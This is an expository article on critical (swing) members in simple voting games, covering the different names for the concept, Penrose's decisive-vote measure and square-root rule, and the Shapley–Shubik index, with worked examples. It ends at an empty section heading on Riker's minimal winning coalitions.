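# Critical (swing) members in simple games: definitions, names and their role in power indices

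## What a simple game is and what makes a member critical

In voting theory, a member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without that member. Researchers use this condition to measure how much influence a voting rule gives each voter. Vote shares alone are a poor guide to influence. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and pass proposals by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so the member with 48 percent has the same influence as the member with 15 percent, despite having more than three times the votes.

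A power index is a formula that measures this influence for each voter under a given rule. The most widely used are the Shapley–Shubik index and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which is often rescaled as the Banzhaf index. Both are based on the occasions when a member is critical, but they weight those occasions differently. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published the underlying idea in 1946, but hardly anyone in the field noticed, and others later reinvented it several times. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace this history in detail in *Voting Power Measurement*. As a result, the same condition has half a dozen names in the literature and, more confusingly, the same name can refer to slightly different conditions.

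### Simple games and weighted games

A simple game is a set of players together with a rule that classifies every possible group of them as winning or losing. The players can be people, or parties, states or shareholders that each cast all their votes one way. A coalition is any group of players, including the group of all players and the empty group. A coalition wins if its members' support is enough to pass a proposal that everyone else opposes; otherwise it loses. With n players there are 2^n coalitions. The rule is usually written as a function v, with v(S) = 1 when the coalition S wins and v(S) = 0 when it loses.

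To exclude absurd rules, the standard definition also requires that the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all players wins, and adding players to a winning coalition never makes it lose. This last condition is called monotonicity, and most of the facts below depend on it. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The Topology of Simple Games*, require only monotonicity, which allows just two more rules, one under which every coalition wins and one under which none does. They trace the notion of a simple game to a 1962 paper by Lloyd Shapley, and a narrower version to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. But the term was in use before 1962, since Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, applied their index to what game theorists knew as "simple games" and "weighted majority games".

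The word "coalition" can mislead because members of a coalition need only be on the same side, without having agreed on anything. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) avoid the word for this reason in *A Priori Voting Power*. They also object to "losing coalition", since people who defeat a bill by voting no have won in the ordinary sense. They work with divisions instead. A division assigns a yes or no vote to every voter, so n voters have 2^n divisions, and the decision rule determines which of them pass the bill. The yes camp of each division is a coalition in the game theorist's sense, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

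Many familiar examples are weighted games, written [q; w1, ..., wn]. Each player has a weight of zero or more, and a coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least the quota q. Napel's council is [50.1; 48, 37, 15], which is the same game as [2; 1, 1, 1] because the same coalitions win.

Some rules cannot be expressed with weights. Valentiner and Volić give an example with four players, in which a coalition wins if it contains both 1 and 2, or both 3 and 4. Suppose this rule had weights and a quota q. Players 1 and 2 would together have at least q, and so would 3 and 4, so all four would have at least 2q. But {1, 3} and {2, 4} both lose, so each pair would have less than q and all four would have less than 2q, which is a contradiction. The procedure for amending the Canadian constitution is a real rule that has no such weights. Critical members can still be found under these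 rules, because the definition refers only to winning and losing.

*The Power of the Largest Player* (Kurz, 2018) gives an example of a weighted game in which four property owners, A, B, C and D, hold 50, 26, 15 and 9 percent of the shares in a community association that decides by a two-thirds majority. The same game can be written as [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], where 5 is the quota and the other numbers are the owners' weights. Five of the sixteen coalitions win: AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. C holds more shares than D, but swapping one for the other never changes whether a coalition wins. This is easier to see from their equal weights than from the percentages.

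### Finding the critical members

Player i is critical in a coalition S if i belongs to S, S wins, and S loses once i leaves. Powers (2019), in *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System*, states the condition in this form. In terms of the function v it is

v(S) − v(S without i) = 1.

Monotonicity rules out a difference of −1, so the left-hand side is always 0 or 1. Summing it over all coalitions that contain i therefore gives the number of coalitions in which i is critical. Each such coalition is a swing for i, and their number is i's swing count.

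In a weighted game, a member of a winning coalition is critical if the other members' combined weight is below the quota. For [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], the combined weights left after removing each member are as follows, with those below 5 in bold.

| Winning coalition | Weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without D | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 5 | **2** | **3** | – | – | A, B |
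| ABC | 6 | **3** | **4** | 5 | – | A, B |
| ABD | 6 | **3** | **4** | – | 5 | A, B |
| ACD | 5 | **2** | – | **4** | **4** | A, C, D |
| ABCD | 7 | **4** | 5 | 6 | 6 | A |
| Swing count | | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |

The swing counts are not proportional to the weights. B has twice C's weight but three times its swings, and A has three times C's weight but five times its swings. A member of a winning coalition is also not necessarily critical to it. C belongs to three of the five winning coalitions but is critical only in ACD. In ABC its vote is surplus because A and B already have the 5 they need.

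Every member of AB and ACD is critical. These are the minimal winning coalitions, meaning winning coalitions that contain no smaller winning coalition. The usual definition requires every proper subset to lose, but because the game is monotonic, it is enough to check the removal of each member separately. If ACD loses whenever one member leaves, it also loses when more than one leaves. Marques-Silva, Mencía and Mencía (2024) stress in *The Sets of Power* how much work this saves. ACD has seven proper subsets, counting the empty one, but needs only three checks, and the difference grows quickly for larger coalitions.

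Monotonicity also explains why the largest coalition has so few critical members. A player who is critical in a large coalition is also critical in every smaller winning coalition inside it that includes them, because the members who remain when the player leaves are a subset of a coalition that already loses. But a player who is critical in a small coalition may not be critical in a larger one. A and B both remain critical when C joins AB, but B stops being critical when D joins as well, because A, C and D can win without B.

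A winning coalition may have no critical members. When all three members of Napel's council vote yes, any one of them could drop out and the coalition would still win. The lecture slides *Sequential Coalitions* explain that none, some or all of a coalition's members can be critical. Kurz calls a coalition critical for i when i is critical in it, so the other members of a "critical coalition" may not be critical.

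Powers sorts swings by the size of the coalition, which is sometimes useful. A has one swing of size two, three of size three and one of size four. B has one of size two and two of size three, and C and D each have one of size three. The Shapley–Shubik index weights swings by size, while the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives every swing the same weight.

### Leaving, joining, switching and arriving

The definition so far is based on a member leaving a winning coalition. Other authors base theirs on a player joining a losing coalition, a voter switching a vote, or the players arriving one after another.

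A player i can also be critical by joining a losing coalition that wins once i comes in. In the running example, A can do this for B, BC, BD, CD and BCD; B for A, AC and AD; C for AD only; and D for AC only. The counts are again 5, 3, 1 and 1, because each case of leaving corresponds to exactly one case of joining that involves the same two coalitions. For example, removing B from its swing ABC leaves the losing coalition AC, and adding B back to AC restores the winning coalition ABC.

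Das (2009), in *Criticality in Games with Multiple Levels of Approval*, gives each direction its own name. A player is "decreasingly critical" to the winning coalition and "increasingly critical" to the losing one, and the two sets together form the "total critical" set. Counting the total set counts every pair twice, which gives 10, 6, 2 and 2 for the running example. The matching depends on voters having only yes and no to choose from. It fails when they can also abstain, which is the case Das mainly studies.

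Felsenthal and Machover call a voter decisive in a division if the voter could reverse the outcome by switching his or her vote. This definition covers no voters as well as yes voters, so it gives twice the count obtained from yes voters alone. Their example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community under its 1958 rule. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, with a quota of 12. The 64 possible divisions form 32 pairs that differ only in Belgium's vote. Belgium is decisive when the other members cast 10 or 11 yes votes. This happens only when the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large countries vote yes, whichever way Luxembourg votes. There are three ways to choose the two large countries and two ways for Luxembourg to vote, which makes 6 pairs. Felsenthal and Machover therefore report Belgium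 as decisive in 6 of the 32 pairs, or 12 of the 64 divisions.

Both fractions are 3/16. Doubling the count doesn't change the fraction as long as the denominator doubles too, and the doubling cancels in any index that reports only each player's share of the total. But dividing a count of divisions from one paper by the number of pairs from another gives the wrong fraction. For A in the running example, the correct fractions are 5 of 8 pairs or 10 of 16 divisions.

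Shapley and Shubik's index instead uses orderings. The players join one at a time, and the pivot is the player who first makes the growing coalition win. In the order A, C, B, D, the running total goes 3, 4, 6, 7, and B is the pivot. In the order C, B, A, D, it goes 1, 3, 6, 7, and A is the pivot. In both orders, the coalition first wins when it consists of A, B and C. A and B are both critical in that coalition, and whichever of them joins last is the pivot. The pivot is always critical in the coalition it forms with the players who joined before it. In each order, the index credits only the pivot, not any critical member who joined earlier.

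Unlike a coalition, an ordering always has exactly one pivot. As players join in order, the coalition goes from empty and losing to complete and winning. By monotonicity, it cannot become losing again once it is winning, so exactly one player's arrival changes it from losing to winning.

Kurz and Napel (2018) also consider a roll call in which players vote yes or no in sequence. The pivotal voter is the one whose vote secures the required majority or makes it impossible for the others to reach it. If A votes first in the running example and votes no, A is pivotal, because nothing can pass without A. If everybody votes yes, A cannot be pivotal when voting first, because A's 3 votes fall short of the 5 required.

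### Dummies, vetoers and dictators

A dummy is a player who is critical in no coalition. Luxembourg was a dummy under the 1958 rule, even though it had one vote. The other five countries had even weights, so their yes votes added up to either at least 12, which was enough to win, or at most 10, which Luxembourg's single vote could not raise to 12. A player can be a dummy even when its weight is close to everyone else's. In [10; 5, 5, 4], an example from *Sequential Coalitions*, the player with 4 votes is a dummy, because the two players with 5 votes can win together and neither can win with only the third player.

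A vetoer belongs to every winning coalition and is therefore critical in each one, since no coalition can win without the vetoer. Conversely, a player who is critical in every winning coalition must be a vetoer. If some coalition won without player i, it would still win with i added, and i would not be critical in the enlarged coalition. Valentiner and Volić describe the same role through blocking. A losing coalition is blocking if the players outside it also lose, and a vetoer is a blocking coalition of one. In the running example, the vetoer is A, who has 3 votes while the other three players have 4 between them, so neither side can pass anything without the other.

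In a game with a dictator, a coalition wins exactly when it contains the dictator. The dictator is therefore critical in all 2^(n−1) of those coalitions, and everyone else is a dummy. In *Sequential Coalitions* the dictator is "Mom", who has 26 votes in [22; 26, 5, 5, 4]. A vetoer need not be a dictator. For example, A is critical in only five of the eight coalitions that contain A, because the other three (A alone, AC and AD) lose. A player who can win alone is called a passer, and a vetoer who is also a passer is a dictator.

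### Names for the same condition

In a footnote, Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute some of the terms to earlier works. They credit the concept of a critical element to Shapley and Shubik's 1954 paper, and "swing" to a 1979 paper by Dubey and Shapley and a 1983 survey by Lucas. They attribute "decisive" to Banzhaf in 1965, Lucas, Felsenthal and Machover's 1998 book and a 2003 French survey, and "marginal" to Lucas alone.

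Other sources support much of this list. Das quotes Shapley and Shubik on a member's chance "of being critical to the success of a winning coalition". *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) refers to the ways in which a voter can effect a "swing" in the outcome, and uses "pivotal" for a voter's place in an order of support. Felsenthal and Machover use "decisive" and mention "critical" as an alternative. But the word "decisive" is older than the footnote suggests. Penrose wrote in 1946 of situations in which an individual "can be decisive", in a passage that Felsenthal and Machover reprint in their history of the subject. They report that Banzhaf's 1965 paper counted the "voting combinations" in which a voter can affect the outcome.

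Napel treats "pivotal" and "crucial" as synonyms of "critical", but the footnote covers neither. Napel and Widgrén (2001) prefer "crucial" in *Inferior Players in Simple Games*. The lecture slides *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* use "pivotal" without ordering the players, and use "swing" for the losing coalition instead of the winning one. The table gives each condition, and the last column shows the cases that meet it for player B in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1].

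| Name | Source | Exact condition | Cases for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| critical | Powers | i is in S, S wins, and S without i loses | AB, ABC, ABD |
| critical | Das | i makes a winning coalition lose by leaving or a losing one win by joining | AB, ABC, ABD, and A, AC, AD |
| crucial member; "has a swing in S" | Napel and Widgrén | S wins, and i turns it into a losing coalition by leaving | AB, ABC, ABD |
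| marginal | Lucas, according to Marques-Silva and colleagues | another name for critical | AB, ABC, ABD |
| pivotal, crucial, critical or decisive | Napel | v(S with i) − v(S) = 1, for S without i | A, AC, AD |
| swing | Napel | the pair (S, S with i), where only S with i wins | (A, AB), (AC, ABC), (AD, ABD) |
| swing | *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* | a losing coalition that wins once i joins | A, AC, AD |
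| decisive | Felsenthal and Machover | reversing i's vote in a division reverses the outcome | 6 of 16 divisions |
| pivotal | Marques-Silva and colleagues | i is the first in an ordering who, with those before, makes a winning coalition | 6 of 24 orderings |
| pivotal | Kurz and Napel | in a roll call, i secures the majority or makes it impossible for others | 96 of 384 roll calls |

The 384 roll calls combine each of the 24 orderings with each of the 16 ways of voting. Most of the differences are in how the definitions record the same facts, and the static definitions all rest on the same three pairs of coalitions. The name "pivotal" needs care because it picks out one player when there is an ordering but can apply to several when there isn't.

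Several of these words also have other meanings. "Decisive", for example, can describe a whole game. Napel calls a simple game decisive if exactly one camp wins however the players split into two camps. Napel and Widgrén require only that at least one camp wins. The running example is not decisive under either definition, because AC and BD both lose, although each of its four players is decisive in some coalition. In social choice theory, a decisive set is a group that can impose its shared preference, which is closer to a winning coalition than to a critical member.

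"Dummy" also has a wider technical sense. In *Principal Component Analysis and Power Indices*, Molinero, Monsó and Samaniego (2026) reserve "null player" for someone who never affects the outcome, and define a dummy as a player who adds to every coalition exactly what that player would achieve alone. In a simple game, this definition covers both null players, who add 0 to every coalition, and a dictator, the most powerful player possible, who adds 1 to every coalition.

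In election commentary, "swing" also means the change in a party's share of the vote between two elections, which has nothing to do with critical members. The term "swing state" is closer in meaning. The Mathematics Democracy Institute explains that voters in a swing state are more powerful because a handful of votes can change the result, as 537 votes in Florida did in the contest between Bush and Gore. But a swing state is one whose own result is in doubt, while a swing in a simple game does not depend on how anyone is likely to vote. A large state that always backs the same party is not a swing state, but it is critical in many coalitions when the Electoral College is treated as a weighted game.

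## Penrose's decisive vote, 1946–1952

People have treated American states as blocs of votes since the time of the Constitution. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention of 1787, left it early and campaigned against ratification. In January 1788 he argued in *Genuine Information V* that seats in the House of Representatives should not be proportional to population, because a large delegation that voted as one would have more influence than its share of the seats. Virginia was to have ten seats and Delaware one. By his count, Virginia could join four other states and outvote the remaining eight in 64 ways, while Delaware could do so in only 2. He concluded that Virginia had 32 times Delaware's chance of carrying a measure.

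The thirteen delegations were to have 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 members, with 33 votes needed to win. A recount gives Virginia 69 combinations, not Martin's 64, but confirms his figure for Delaware. The four largest delegations had only 32 votes together, so every member of a winning group of five states was critical. Martin was therefore counting swings, though only in groups of five. Felsenthal and Machover think his argument relates a state's power to the number of minimal winning coalitions it belongs to, which is closest to an index that Holler proposed much later.

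Counting swings of every size gives a very different ratio. Virginia has 1,716 and Delaware 160, so Virginia's power is 10.7 times Delaware's. Martin was barely right that the ratio was above ten, and Felsenthal and Machover conclude that he had no real grounds for complaint about that House. The political scientist William Riker nevertheless called Martin's argument "the first power index". *Martin Voting Power Index*, a note on a University of Maryland, Baltimore County website, says that Martin never proposed a summary measure.

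### Being on the winning side and being decisive

Penrose proposed a measure of voting power in a 1946 article, "The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting". He defined a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. The winning side includes people who vote no when a bill is blocked. He stated, without proof, that this power equals half the chance that the voter can be decisive.

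Both chances depend on how the other people vote. Penrose assumed that they are "indifferent" and vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover take this to mean that each voter independently votes yes or no with probability 1/2, which makes all 2^n divisions equally likely. In the preface to his 1952 book, Penrose conceded that the assumption "does not correspond closely with the facts as usually understood", but argued that nobody can easily predict an elected representative's future decisions. This defence treats random voting as a description of what an observer doesn't know about future votes. There was a long dispute over whether it is good enough.

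Let r be the chance that the outcome agrees with player i's vote, and ψ the chance that i is critical, counting both yes and no votes. Penrose's claim is that r − 1/2 = ψ/2, or

r = (1 + ψ)/2.

To prove it, group the 2^n divisions into 2^(n−1) pairs that differ only in i's vote. If i is critical in a pair, the outcome follows i's vote both times, so i is on the winning side in both divisions. If i is not critical, the outcome is the same in both, and i agrees with it in exactly one. With s critical pairs, i is on the winning side in

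2s + (2^(n−1) − s) = 2^(n−1) + s

divisions. Dividing by 2^n gives r = 1/2 + s/2^n. Since ψ = s/2^(n−1), the last term is ψ/2.

In the running example [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], B is critical in three of the eight pairs. B is on the winning side in both divisions of each of those three pairs and in one division of each of the other five, which makes 11 divisions out of 16. So r = 11/16, which equals (1 + 3/8)/2.

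| Player | Swing count | ψ | r | Power as defined in 1946 (r − 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5/8 | 13/16 | 5/16 |
| B | 3 | 3/8 | 11/16 | 3/16 |
| C | 1 | 1/8 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| D | 1 | 1/8 | 9/16 | 1/16 |

Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006), in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, reach the same identity by counting winning coalitions. Suppose ω coalitions win and ω_i of them contain i. Each of the ω − ω_i winning coalitions without i still wins when i joins, and these enlarged coalitions are exactly the winning coalitions that contain i but don't need it. The remaining ω_i − (ω − ω_i) = 2ω_i − ω coalitions containing i are its swings. B belongs to four of the five winning coalitions, so it has 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 swings, a count that doesn't require testing what happens when B leaves.

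The proof holds under weaker assumptions than Penrose's. The other players can vote in any pattern, however correlated, as long as i votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of them. Their voting pattern affects the value of ψ but not the relation between r and ψ.

Penrose subtracted one half because even a powerless voter is often on the winning side. Luxembourg, the dummy in the 1958 Council of Ministers, was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 divisions, as Felsenthal and Machover point out, and France in only 42. From those two numbers alone, a reader might think Luxembourg had about three quarters of France's influence, though Luxembourg had none.

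### When an even split makes a voter decisive

Penrose took "decisive" to mean that the other voters split evenly. That is correct when each voter has one vote and an ordinary majority decides, but not under most other rules.

In a group of five people with one vote each, if three yes votes are enough to pass a bill, a voter is decisive exactly when the other four split two against two, which has a chance of 6/16. If the rule requires four yes votes, a voter is decisive only when three of the others vote yes and one votes no, which has a chance of 4/16. Under unanimity, all four others must vote yes, and the chance falls to 1/16. The identity r = (1 + ψ)/2 holds in all three cases.

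Ordinary majorities have a small exception too. When the total number of voters is even, each voter faces an odd number of others, who can't split equally. A voter is then decisive when the others cast one more yes than no, according to *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008).

Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, point out that Penrose always assumed a simple majority but let people form blocs that cast several votes together. A bloc is decisive when the others split evenly enough for its votes to settle the result, so a larger bloc is decisive over a wider range of splits. Even fairly small blocs can be powerful. Suppose 1,000 people always vote together while a million others vote by coin toss. The number of yes votes among the million has a standard deviation of 500, so the bloc can decide any vote in which that number is within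 one standard deviation of half a million. This happens about 68 percent of the time, and by Penrose's identity the bloc gets its way about 84 percent of the time.

### The square-root rule

Penrose's main subject in 1946 was an assembly in which each nation has one representative. He asked how much power each representative should have if every citizen is to have the same influence, whatever the size of their country. To answer this, he needed the probability that a large electorate splits evenly, and *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) follows his derivation.

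If a country has 2j + 1 voters, a given voter is decisive when exactly j of the other 2j vote yes. The chance of this is

P = (2j)! / (j! × j! × 2^(2j)).

Stirling's approximation, m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)^m, turns the numerator into √(4πj) × (2j/e)^(2j) and j! × j! into 2πj × (j/e)^(2j). The powers of j/e and of 2 cancel, leaving

P ≈ 1/√(πj) ≈ √(2/(πN)),

where N is the number of voters. For 101 voters the approximation gives 0.0798 and the exact value is 0.0796. A voter among a million has a chance of about 1 in 1,250, and a voter among four million about 1 in 2,500. So a fourfold increase in population halves a citizen's chance of being decisive. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) stresses this point, because the intuitive case for weights proportional to population assumes that the chance would fall to a quarter.

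A citizen can change the assembly's decision only by being decisive at home while the country's representative is decisive in the assembly. Penrose assumed that representatives vote as the majority of their citizens wish. Under random voting the two events are independent, so the citizen's overall chance is the product

√(2/(πN)) × ψ of the representative.

For this to be the same in every country, ψ must be proportional to √N, which is Penrose's square-root rule. A country with four times the population of another should have twice its voting power in the assembly.

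By the same reasoning, Martin could have complained that each Virginian member had about 2.6 times the power of Delaware's lone member, if each House delegation decided its bloc vote by majority. A Virginian is decisive within the delegation when exactly five of the other nine members vote yes, which has a probability of 126/512, or about 0.246. Virginia's bloc has 10.7 times the power of Delaware's member, and multiplying the two figures gives 2.6. UMBC also puts the advantage at more than two and a half times and calls this a much better founded objection than the one Martin made.

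The rule requires each country's power, not its weight, to be proportional to the square root of its number of voters, so that citizens of different countries have equal influence. If four countries have 9, 4, 1 and 1 million voters, the square roots are in the ratio 3:2:1:1. Using these as weights with a quota of 5 gives the running example, where power is in the ratio 5:3:1:1. A citizen of the largest country then has 1.67 times the influence of a citizen of either smallest country, and a citizen of the second largest has 1.5 times.

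In larger assemblies the problem mostly disappears if the quota is well chosen. Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated that with 27 EU members, square-root weights and a quota of 61.4 percent, each country's share of power almost exactly equals its share of the weight. Germany had about 183 times Luxembourg's population but would have had less than 14 times its weight. Machover (2007) argues in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* that any quota between about 55 and 69 percent would work nearly as well. Poland pressed for a version of this scheme at the EU summit of June 2007 but won little support. A few scientific bodies have used square-root voting, including the International Genetics Federation and the International Mycological Association.

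The square root comes from assuming that voters decide independently. If everyone in a country always agreed, a citizen's influence would fall in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites later work in which realistic polarisation between constituencies makes proportional weights fair again.

### The 1952 version

Penrose returned to voting in *On the Objective Study of Crowd Behaviour*, a 73-page book on a wide range of topics. There he doubled his earlier definition of power to 2r − 1, which by his own identity equals ψ, now known as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. B's power in the running example therefore rises from 3/16 to 3/8. The new scale conveniently runs from 0 for a dummy to 1 for a dictator, but Felsenthal and Machover found nothing in the book that explains the change. The book's text does not mention the 1946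 article, although its bibliography lists it.

The book also has a formula for weighted voting. When there are many voters, each with a small part of the total weight, and the quota is half the total, Penrose's approximation is

ψ_i ≈ w_i × √(2/(π × the sum of all squared weights)).

If every weight is 1, the sum is the number of voters and the formula reduces to the chance of an even split. The square root is the same for every voter, so the formula implies that the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights as the assembly grows.

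Penrose only outlined a proof, and Lindner and Machover show that his conditions are not sufficient. If one voter has 1 vote and all the others have 2 each, the voter with 1 vote is a dummy when the number of others is odd and exactly as powerful as each of them when it is even. As more voters are added, the ratio of that voter's power to another's therefore alternates between 0 and 1 instead of approaching 1/2, the ratio of their weights. Lindner and Machover regard such cases as contrived. They prove the result for whole-number weights that take finitely many values, provided that the values occurring infinitely often have no common divisor above 1, and they conjecture that the result almost always holds.

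### Why so few people noticed

Felsenthal and Machover report that mainstream writing on voting power hardly mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s, and they explain this partly by politics. They believe the founding of the United Nations prompted his work, and Machover adds that Penrose, like many people at the time, hoped the UN would become a federal world government. The Cold War ended that hope and most of the practical interest in how to divide votes in a world assembly.

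His papers partly support this account of his purpose. Wellcome Collection's *Statistics of Elections*, a catalogue entry for one of his files, lists a piece called "Equitable voting in the United Nations" alongside typescripts of the 1946 article and notes on it by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. But the file's earliest material dates from 1944, before the UN existed, and the later book put voting under the heading of crowd behaviour. Penrose probably had a broader interest in the statistics of groups and found an application for it in the UN.

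Neither the publisher of the 1952 book nor the people Penrose sent it to were an obvious route to the political scientists and game theorists who would soon take up the subject. The book came from H. K. Lewis, a medical publisher, and one of the enquiries about a French translation came from a bee research station. Wellcome Collection's *Correspondence*, which documents the publication, shows that Penrose sent copies to people at the *British Medical Journal*, *The Lancet* and the *New Statesman*.

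Others, including Banzhaf and Rae in the 1960s, therefore had to rediscover parts of the theory. Felsenthal and Machover note that Dubey and Shapley, writing in 1979, thought the identity linking r and ψ had gone unnoticed for several years after 1969, although Penrose had stated it in 1946. Most readers of Shapley and Shubik's 1954 paper had never heard of Penrose, so they credited Shapley and Shubik with inventing the measurement of voting power.

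## Shapley and Shubik's pivot, 1953–1964

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now called the Shapley value, a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. A year later he and the economist Martin Shubik applied it to voting in committees and legislatures.

Shapley's value applies to games in which each coalition S has a worth v(S), the amount its members can obtain by working together. Suppose A can earn 10 alone, B can earn 20 alone, and the two can earn 50 together. If A joins first, A adds 10 and B adds 40. If B joins first, B adds 20 and A adds 30. A player's value is the average amount the player adds over all possible orders, which is 20 for A and 30 for B. Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*.

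In a simple game, a winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0. Only the pivot in each ordering of the players adds to the coalition's worth, so a player's value is the share of the n! orderings in which that player is the pivot. This share is the Shapley–Shubik index. Shapley and Shubik described power as the chance of being critical to a winning coalition's success, but their index counts pivots.

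Shapley and Shubik wanted to help people who design or revise legislatures. They warned in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias its designers never intended. One of their examples was the US Congress, which represents people both by state and by population, making the combined effect hard even to describe. They also claimed that any way of assigning power other than theirs would be inconsistent, a claim Felsenthal and Machover dispute.

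### From orderings to critical members

The index can be calculated from swings without listing any orderings. Suppose player i is critical in a coalition S with s members. For i to be the pivot who completes S, three things must happen in turn:

- The other s − 1 members of S arrive first, in any of (s − 1)! orders.
- Player i arrives next.
- The n − s players outside S arrive last, in any of (n − s)! orders.

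So i completes S as the pivot in exactly (s − 1)!(n − s)! orderings.

Every ordering in which i is the pivot comes from exactly one swing in this way, because a pivot is always critical in the coalition he or she completes. Adding up the orderings for all of i's swings and dividing by n! gives

index of i = sum of (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! over all coalitions S in which i is critical.

Some papers, including *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018), let S stand for the coalition before i joins. Their weight, s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, looks different but gives the same result because their S has one member fewer.

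The formula saves much work because only 2^(n−1) coalitions contain i. For the Electoral College, treated as a game with 51 players, that is about 10^15 coalitions instead of about 10^66 orderings. Even 10^15 was far too many to check one by one in the early 1960s, so Irwin Mann and Shapley first estimated the states' indices by random sampling. In *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) then found a way to calculate the indices exactly and confirmed their earlier finding that the Electoral College is systematically biased towards the larger states.

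### Why the size of the coalition matters

With four players, a swing in a coalition of one or four corresponds to 6 of the 24 orderings, and a swing in a coalition of two or three to only 2. The difference grows quickly with the number of players. With ten players, a swing in the coalition of all ten has weight 1/10, while a swing in a coalition of five has weight 1/1,260.

The Shapley–Shubik index gives each coalition size the same total weight. A player is equally likely to arrive in any of the n places, so the coalitions of each size that contain the player share a weight of 1/n. With ten players, the one coalition of size ten therefore has the same weight as all 126 coalitions of size five that contain a given player.

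We can therefore also calculate the index by finding, for each size, the fraction of coalitions containing i in which i is critical, and then averaging these fractions over all sizes. Among the coalitions containing A in the running example [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], A is critical in none of size one, a third of size two, and all of sizes three and four. A's index is the average of 0, 1/3, 1 and 1, which is 7/12.

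The table gives the full calculation by the first method. Each entry is the number of orderings in which the player is the pivot and completes that coalition.

| Coalition | Size | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| ABC | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| ABD | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| ACD | 3 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| ABCD | 4 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Orderings as pivot | | 14 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
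| Shapley–Shubik index | | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Share of all swings | | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The last two rows differ only because of ABCD. Nine of the ten swings have a weight of 2/24, but A's swing in ABCD has a weight of 6/24. If that swing counted for 2 orderings like the others, A would have 10 out of 20, the same share as in a plain count of swings. A gains from the heavier weight because A is a vetoer.

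Only players with a veto can be critical in the coalition of all players, so they receive all the extra weight on that coalition. The extra weight on coalitions of size one goes only to players who can win alone. Many voting rules have neither kind of player, and under those rules the weighting usually makes less difference.

### Councils, Congress and shareholders

The 1954 paper has a formula for how power is divided between a council and someone whose approval is also needed, such as a mayor. If the council has N members and M of them must vote for a measure, the ratio of the mayor's power to the council's is N − M + 1 : M. This is because the mayor is equally likely to arrive after any number of councillors from 0 to N. The mayor is the pivot if at least M councillors have already arrived, which is true for N − M + 1 of the N + 1 possibilities. In the other M, a councillor is the pivot.

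With ten councillors and a requirement of six votes, the mayor has 5/11 of the power. Raising the requirement to eight votes cuts the mayor's share to 3/11. So making it harder for the council to pass anything increases the council's share, and Shapley and Shubik state this as a general rule for systems in which every component must approve. The rule makes sense if power includes the ability to block, but a larger share doesn't mean that the council passes more measures.

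Congress is more complicated because it can override the President. A bill passes if the President and a majority of each chamber support it, or if two-thirds of each chamber do. Suppose each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orderings equally likely. Because both chambers are large, about half the members of each have arrived by time 1/2 and about two-thirds by time 2/3. The President is therefore the pivot if they arrive roughly between those two times, which gives them about a sixth of the power. The two chambers share the rest almost equally, since they are about equally likely to be the last to reach the majority they need.

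The House, the Senate and the President have power in a ratio of roughly 5:5:2. With 435 representatives and 96 senators, as in 1954, the ratio for one representative, one senator and the President is roughly 2:9:350. If Congress could not override a veto, the President would be the pivot almost every time he arrived in the second half of the period, so he would have nearly half the power. Powers proves that the President also ranks above a senator, and a senator above a representative, under other power indices, though the gaps vary by index.

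Shapley and Shubik also considered companies with a few large shareholders and many small ones. Suppose one shareholder has 40 percent of the votes, thousands of small shareholders have the other 60 percent, and a simple majority decides. The large shareholder is the pivot if the small shareholders who arrive earlier hold between 10 and 50 percent of the votes. This happens in two-thirds of the orderings, so the shareholder with 40 percent of the votes has about 67 percent of the power.

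Small shareholders generally do better when there is more than one large one. In a footnote, Shapley and Shubik add that with two large shareholders of equal size, the small ones have more power per share than the large ones. This is true if the two large shareholders have 30 percent each. A small shareholder is then the pivot whenever one large shareholder arrives before half of the small ones have arrived and the other arrives after that point. The chance of that is 1/2, so the small shareholders have half the power with 40 percent of the votes.

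But the footnote's claim does not hold for every size of the large holdings. If the two large shareholders have 20 percent each, the small ones have 60 percent of the votes but only about 56 percent of the power. The small shareholders' share of power exceeds their share of votes only if the two large ones together hold more than half the votes. In that case the large shareholders could also take full control by combining, which fits Shapley and Shubik's remark that the situation looks highly unstable.

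### Riker's minimal winning coalition

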